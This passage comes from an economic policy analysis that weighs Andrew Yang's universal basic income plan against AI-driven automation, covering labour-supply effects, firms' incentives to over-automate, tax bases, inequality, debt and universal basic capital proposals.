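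The taxes push more clearly towards less work, but no pilot taxed its participants to fund the payments. A consumption tax of 33 percent, roughly what a full dividend would need, would cut what an hour's pay buys by a quarter. Burtless estimates that men work 0.9 percent fewer hours when the reward for an hour falls by 10 percent, so this tax would reduce their hours by about 2.2 percent. This would come on top of the effect of the cash itself, which is about twice as large. People who paid more in tax than they received would feel poorer and might work more to compensate. Even so, in Daruich and Fernández's long-run model with a consumption tax, hours fall by 10 percent, more than twice the fall OpenResearch measured.

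Under Yang's choice rule, people who gave up benefits for the Freedom Dividend would have less reason to cut back on work than recipients in the trial. The trial protected most benefits in Illinois and turned away people on disability benefits or in subsidised housing, so most participants got the cash on top of any benefits they already had. Someone who gave up $800 in food stamps for Yang's $1,000, by contrast, would be only $200 richer and would no longer lose benefits by earning more.

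Finally, all the recent American pilots took place during the pandemic or the recovery, when unemployment fell quickly and employers were soon competing for staff. A recipient who left a job in 2022 could expect to find another. If automation were eliminating jobs, people might keep the ones they had, and those who quit would often leave a vacancy for someone who wanted the job. Both effects would make total employment fall by less than the trials suggest. But workers who had already lost their jobs would have fewer openings to return to, and an extra month or two out of work could do more lasting harm than it did in 2022.

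## Whether automation strengthens the case

In 2018 Andrew Yang predicted that technology could take one in three American jobs within 12 years. Eight of those years have passed.

### The forecast against the record

Yang's figure appears to come from *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, a 2017 report by the consulting firm McKinsey's research arm. McKinsey estimated that up to a third of American workers might have to change occupation by 2030 if firms adopted automation quickly. This was the top of a wide range, and McKinsey also thought a growing economy could create enough new work to replace the old. Yang used the same number but described the changes of occupation as job losses.

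American employment has grown so far, from about 149 million people on payrolls in 2018 to about 159 million in 2025, although the pandemic briefly destroyed more than 20 million jobs. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one also rose slightly, which counts against Yang's view that low unemployment hid people who had given up looking. Heavy-truck driving, his main example of a job threatened by automation, grew from about 1.8 million drivers in 2018 to about 2 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

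The job market is weaker in late 2026, but there is no mass unemployment. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* put unemployment at 4.0 percent, almost the same as in 2018. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. American employers lay off about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so this is roughly 0.3 percent of all layoffs over the period. The count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out companies that simply stop hiring.

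A hiring freeze may affect young workers first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs, even after accounting for other changes at each firm.

But workers whose jobs are exposed to AI will not necessarily lose them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites an estimate that about 80 percent of American workers have jobs that include tasks AI language models could affect. That would include a nurse who dictates notes to an AI model. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites research by Manning and Aguirre finding that people in exposed jobs tend to be better than average at moving to other work. Millions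 would still struggle, many of them clerks and administrators.

Yang's forecast looks very unlikely to come true by 2030, but the past eight years are a poor guide to the next eight. METR, which tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. The effect of a basic income on displaced workers would depend on what happens to them after they lose their jobs.

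### If displaced workers find worse jobs

Dynan and colleagues set out four scenarios for the next 30 years without saying how likely each is. In one, AI eliminates jobs in one occupation after another, perhaps starting with call centres and moving on to some legal work. New jobs appear, but many of the people who lost the old ones don't have the skills for them. At any time, about 3 million people who would otherwise be working are unemployed or have stopped looking for work. By comparison, competition from Chinese imports led to the loss of 1.5 million to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007.

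Two earlier cases are discouraging for displaced workers. Ten years after telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, former operators tended to be in lower-paid work or out of work. Employment in the places hit hardest by Chinese imports generally recovered, but almost entirely because new workers, rather than the displaced ones, took the new jobs.

Suppose a machinist loses a job that paid $40,000 a year and finds another that pays $28,000. A $12,000 dividend would replace the whole loss if the government borrowed the money. Funding the dividend fully would require a VAT of about 33 percent. At that rate, ignoring other taxes, the machinist's $40,000 in wages and dividend would buy what about $30,100 buys today, so the dividend would make up only about $2,100 of the loss. Most of the $12,000 would go back in tax because the tax must also fund everyone else's dividend.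 Wage insurance would give the machinist $6,000 a year for two years at far lower cost.

### If many find no job

In their harshest scenario, Dynan and colleagues assume that unemployment rises by 2 percentage points, the share of adults in the labour force falls by 4 points, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. About 10 million people would be out of work, compared with the nearly 57 million implied by Yang's forecast.

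Unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a person's old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, whereas a UBI doesn't run out.

But targeted help also becomes easier to defend when jobs are scarce. The usual objection to generous unemployment benefits is that people look less hard for work, which matters less if there are few jobs to find. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that benefits should then replace more of a worker's pay. Paying 10 million people $30,000 a year would cost $300 billion. A dividend with the same buying power as Yang's original would pay each of them half as much, at a gross cost of $3.7 trillion.

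This advantage shrinks as the number of people without work grows. Paying $30,000 to 57 million people would cost $1.7 trillion a year, and a benefit that large would give many low-paid workers a reason to quit. Officials would also have to distinguish a third of the workforce from retired people, carers and students. Yang's case for paying everyone would have been stronger if he had been right about the number of lost jobs.

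### If most human labour loses its market value

Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy in which machines can do nearly all valuable work. Most people would live on government payments or income from their own property, so $12,000 a year would be far too little. The choice between a UBI and a negative income tax would hardly matter, because few people would have earnings that reduced their payments.

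The government could instead require people to work for their income. Korinek and Lockwood cite an analysis by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, which found that this makes sense only if work has benefits that people don't consider when deciding whether to work, such as a daily routine or a more stable society.

### Why competing firms may automate too much

In 1964 the Triple Revolution memorandum warned that displaced workers would buy less, so firms would sell less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask why firms that could foresee this would not stop automating.

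In an example using numbers from one of their illustrations, an industry has seven identical firms. A worker costs $100 and an AI system that does the same job costs $30, so replacing the worker saves $70. The replaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and spends half of any income on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $35 in sales. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only $5.

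Each additional job is harder to automate than the last. Suppose the cost of using AI to do one more job rises by $1 for each percentage point of jobs automated. A firm acting alone would automate 65 percent of its jobs, stopping when that cost reaches $65, which is the $70 saving minus its $5 share of the lost sales. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 in lost sales and stop at 35 percent.

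| | Firms decide together | Firms compete |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs automated | 35% | 65% |
| Profit per original job, compared with no automation | +$6.13 | +$1.63 |
| Workers' income per original job | $75.50 | $54.50 |

Workers and owners both do worse when the firms compete. But no firm gains by holding back, because it would give up $70 to protect $5 of its own sales, whatever its rivals did. An agreement to hold back would fail for the same reason. If AI costs $70 instead of $30 and is equally easy to use for every job, each firm replaces all its workers and ends up with $5 less profit per job than before any of them automated.

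Suppose the government pays a UBI worth $20 per original job, and people spend half of it on the industry's products. Workers' income rises by $20 and profits by $10 per job, so everyone is better off. But replacing the next worker still saves each firm $70 and costs it $5 in sales, so it still automates 65 percent of its jobs. Higher profits might also attract new firms, and each firm would then bear a smaller share of the lost sales and automate more. In the example, though, doubling the number of firms to 14 raises the automated share only to 67.5 percent.

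Wage insurance does better on this measure because it goes to the people whose spending would have fallen. If it let workers recover 65 percent of their lost pay instead of 30 percent, firms would automate 67.5 percent of jobs and the best level for the industry would rise to 52.5 percent, halving the gap between the two. A tax of $30 on each automated job would close the gap. A tax on profits would not change how much firms automate, because the level that maximises profit before tax also maximises it after tax. Yang's VAT would not slow automation either. The AI tax he called for in 2026 is closer to what Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend.

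The paper limits its result to an equal payment funded from general revenue, not every kind of UBI. It judges each policy only by whether the policy stops excessive automation, leaving out administrative costs and any effect on work. The model has a single industry and a single period. The paper argues that this understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others, but it accepts that displaced workers may retrain over time. The model also counts incomes in dollars, so it misses what people gain when AI makes goods cheaper. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little rather than too much.

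If the theory is right, profits should fall in industries with mass layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to show this, and describe their finding as a weakness in the economy, not a crisis already under way. The model leaves out the central bank, which could cut interest rates when spending fell, and treats the UBI as money from outside the industry. A VAT would take much of that money back from the same customers, so profits would rise by less than $10.

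### An equal payment and unequal incomes

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that giving everyone the same amount does not narrow the dollar gaps between them.

| | No job | Cashier | Engineer | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original income | $0 | $30,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| With $12,000 each | $12,000 | $42,000 | $162,000 | $150,000 |
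| With $12,000 each and a 20% income tax | $12,000 | $36,000 | $132,000 | $120,000 |

A UBI narrows the income gap entirely through the tax that funds it. A UBI funded by a tax on profits would therefore reduce inequality more than the same UBI funded by a tax on wages, because ownership of capital is much more concentrated than the ability to work.

This depends on how one measures inequality. Growiec and colleagues use the variance, which measures how far incomes lie from the average, and note that other measures would change slightly. In this example, the change is larger. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has everything, falls from 0.56 to 0.46 with the payment alone and to 0.44 when the tax is added. For the person with no job, going from nothing to $12,000 matters more than either measure reflects. But the payment alone,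 shown in the middle row, cannot last because the $36,000 has to be funded.

The payment must also keep up with the economy. Yang's campaign promised to raise the dividend in line with the cost of living. When he proposed it, $12,000 was about a sixth of average income per adult. If average income grew by 5 percent a year after inflation, a dividend linked to prices would fall to about a tenth of that average after ten years and 6 percent after twenty. The dividend would buy as much as before, but people who relied on it would fall further behind the owners of the machines.

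Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest linking the payment to total output or to income from capital. They expect capital's share of income to approach 100 percent if AI can replace people in every essential task, so either link would give nearly the same result in the long run. Capital owners would have a reason to lobby for a payment that grew more slowly.

### What the government could still tax

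American governments rely heavily on taxing pay. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. Korinek and Lockwood derive a formula for the most that a tax on pay could raise as the labour share falls. The table applies their formula, assuming that a 10 percent cut in take-home pay leads people to work about 5 percent less.

| Labour share | Tax rate on pay that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
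|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

All American taxes currently raise about 25 percent of GDP. If the labour share fell to 30 percent, the government would have to take 87 percent of everyone's pay to raise about that much. That share of GDP might be more dollars than today if AI made the economy much larger, but it would be a small part of what the country could afford.

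Korinek and Lockwood think a consumption tax, which also applies to spending from dividends and savings, should become the main tax as labour loses importance.

| Tax on | Today | Machines do most of the work | AI systems also use most of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Main | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Consumption | Supporting | Main | Irrelevant |
| Income from capital | Supporting | Supporting | Main |

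Automation supports Yang's choice of tax more clearly than it supports his payment. One of the main drawbacks of a VAT today is that it reduces the reward for work, which matters less as fewer people work for a living. Korinek and Lockwood show that in the extreme case of no human labour, a government could keep raising the tax and sharing out the revenue until everyone consumed nearly the same amount, without discouraging saving.

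Real governments would reach a limit long before that. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. Adding a dividend that costs 11 to 12 percent of GDP would raise it to roughly 55 percent. At such rates, more people would avoid the tax by buying on the black market or doing things themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Governments might then need to tax capital income as well, even though that discourages investment.

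A VAT would fail to raise revenue if AI companies stopped producing mainly for people. Suppose a company sells $100 billion of services and spends all the money on data centres. Under a 10 percent VAT, it collects $10 billion from its customers and reclaims $10 billion on its purchases, so the government gets nothing. If AI systems that managed their own resources kept reinvesting like this, Korinek and Lockwood would tax their capital directly, at about 4 percent a year in a simple version of their model. They compare this tax to harvesting a forest, where cutting more now leaves less to grow.

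Growiec and colleagues prefer taxes on capital, including computers and robots, as soon as AI can do all essential work. In their framework, a consumption tax reduces inequality less because it also falls on wages and on the UBI itself. But they deliberately left out saving decisions, so their comparison does not count the investment a capital tax might prevent or drive abroad. Lost investment is the main reason Korinek and Lockwood put consumption taxes first.

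The long-term case for the tax on AI that Yang now favours is weaker. Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become so plentiful that its share of income shrinks, while the computers and robots it runs on become scarce and valuable. A tax on AI output would reduce inequality at first but raise little revenue later. In a separate model, in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) found that the best time to start taxing AI is when it has pushed office workers' pay so low that they begin to consider manual jobs. Until then, the best policy in the model is to subsidise AI, because AI narrows the pay gap between office and manual workers. Adding a UBI does not change this result.

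### Growth, debt and a thinly funded payment

Yang expected economic growth to fund much of the dividend. AI could speed up growth, but this would not necessarily leave money for a UBI.

Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI raised annual productivity growth by half a percentage point, federal debt after 30 years would be lower than official forecasters project by 39 percent of GDP. The reduction would be 49 percent of GDP if all the gains went to the richest fifth, who pay higher tax rates. Without the extra growth, they expect debt to rise from 101 to 175 percent of GDP. Most of the reduction comes from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages.

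In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) studied the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, automation makes the economy 12 percent larger, but budget deficits rise by nearly 1 percent of output because income shifts from wages to profits and governments expand health care and education as demand for them grows. If governments kept those services at their present size, deficits would fall by 1.5 percent of output. These figures cannot be applied directly to the United States, and the model includes neither a UBI nor higher unemployment.

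In both studies, growth helps the budget mainly when public spending grows more slowly than the economy. A UBI linked to output would grow as fast as the economy. The government could let the dividend shrink relative to average income to cover part of its cost, or it could maintain the dividend's relative value and give up most of the budget relief from growth.

The unfunded part of Yang's plan would be about 5 percent of GDP in 2026. Borrowing that share of GDP every year for 30 years would add about 150 percent of GDP to the debt before interest, three times the improvement that Dynan and colleagues expect from faster growth.

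*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates 2,000 households over 600 periods. When a 15 percent income tax funded the UBI, the government had to borrow every year. The interest rate was higher than the growth rate, so the debt grew faster than the economy even without new borrowing, and it ended at about 420 times output per head. No lender would let a real government borrow that much, so the figure shows the direction of the debt rather than its likely size. With a 30 percent income tax, the government stayed solvent.

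In the simulation, the Gini coefficient for wealth was about 0.63 without any government. It fell only to 0.58 with a UBI and an income tax, but to about 0.15 with a yearly wealth tax. Wossnig warns that the model probably exaggerates the wealth tax's effect, because its government takes over shares at their accounting value without disturbing the market.

Wossnig did not include a VAT in this comparison. But Yang's taxes would have covered less than half the cost of the dividend, so his plan resembles the simulated governments that ran into trouble. Raising his VAT to about 33 percent would bring the plan closer to the ones that stayed solvent.

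Bastani and colleagues also found that deficits rise further if foreigners own the new machines, because the country cannot collect consumption tax on profits spent abroad. This is less of a problem for the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, than for European countries that might copy Yang's plan.

### Owned shares and a universal high income

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have suggested different ways to share the gains if machines replace most workers. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, describes Altman's idea as letting people own a share of what AI produces and Musk's as a government-funded "universal high income".

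Altman set out a version of his idea in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, a national fund would collect 2.5 percent of large companies' value in shares and 2.5 percent of the value of landowners' land in cash, then distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. He estimated that each adult might receive about $13,500 a year within a decade, a little more than the Freedom Dividend.

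Economists call the broader idea universal basic capital. Its main advantage is that payments rise automatically with profits, so Congress does not have to keep increasing them. Korinek and Lockwood also see it as insurance. If AI makes its owners enormously rich, everyone shares in the gains, and if it doesn't, the government has not promised money it can't raise. Growiec and colleagues would not let people sell their stakes, because people short of cash would probably sell to richer ones and ownership would become concentrated again.

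Shares would do little, however, for the first people who lose their jobs. Wossnig noted in June 2026 that the leading AI companies were still losing money and did not expect steady profits until about 2029 or 2030. A clerk whom AI replaces in 2027 needs an income before then. At a 4 percent return, paying every adult citizen $15,000 a year would take about $92 trillion in shares, more than all listed American companies were worth at the end of 2025. Owning capital also does not make up for taxing too little. In Wossnig's model, two of the simulated governments that ran out of money had put capital under the ownership of the state or a citizens' fund.

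Musk's "universal high income" is a UBI with a much larger payment. If "high" means $60,000 a year for each adult citizen, it would cost about $14.7 trillion, or nearly half of American GDP in 2026. The economy would have to grow to almost four times its size before that cost took the same share of output as Yang's dividend, which would take nearly 30 years at 5 percent annual growth or about 14 years at 10 percent. Until then, Musk's proposal would require taxes far above any that Yang suggested.

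If growth did reach such rates, the choice between a guaranteed income and shared ownership would be mostly about control. Mureithi worries that technology companies could use a guaranteed payment to win public acceptance of automation while a few people kept the ownership and most of the gains. People would depend on each new Congress to maintain a universal high income, at a time when they could no longer threaten to withhold their labour. Shares they were not allowed to sell would give them a claim on profits that would be harder for politicians to reduce, though Congress could still change the rules of the fund.
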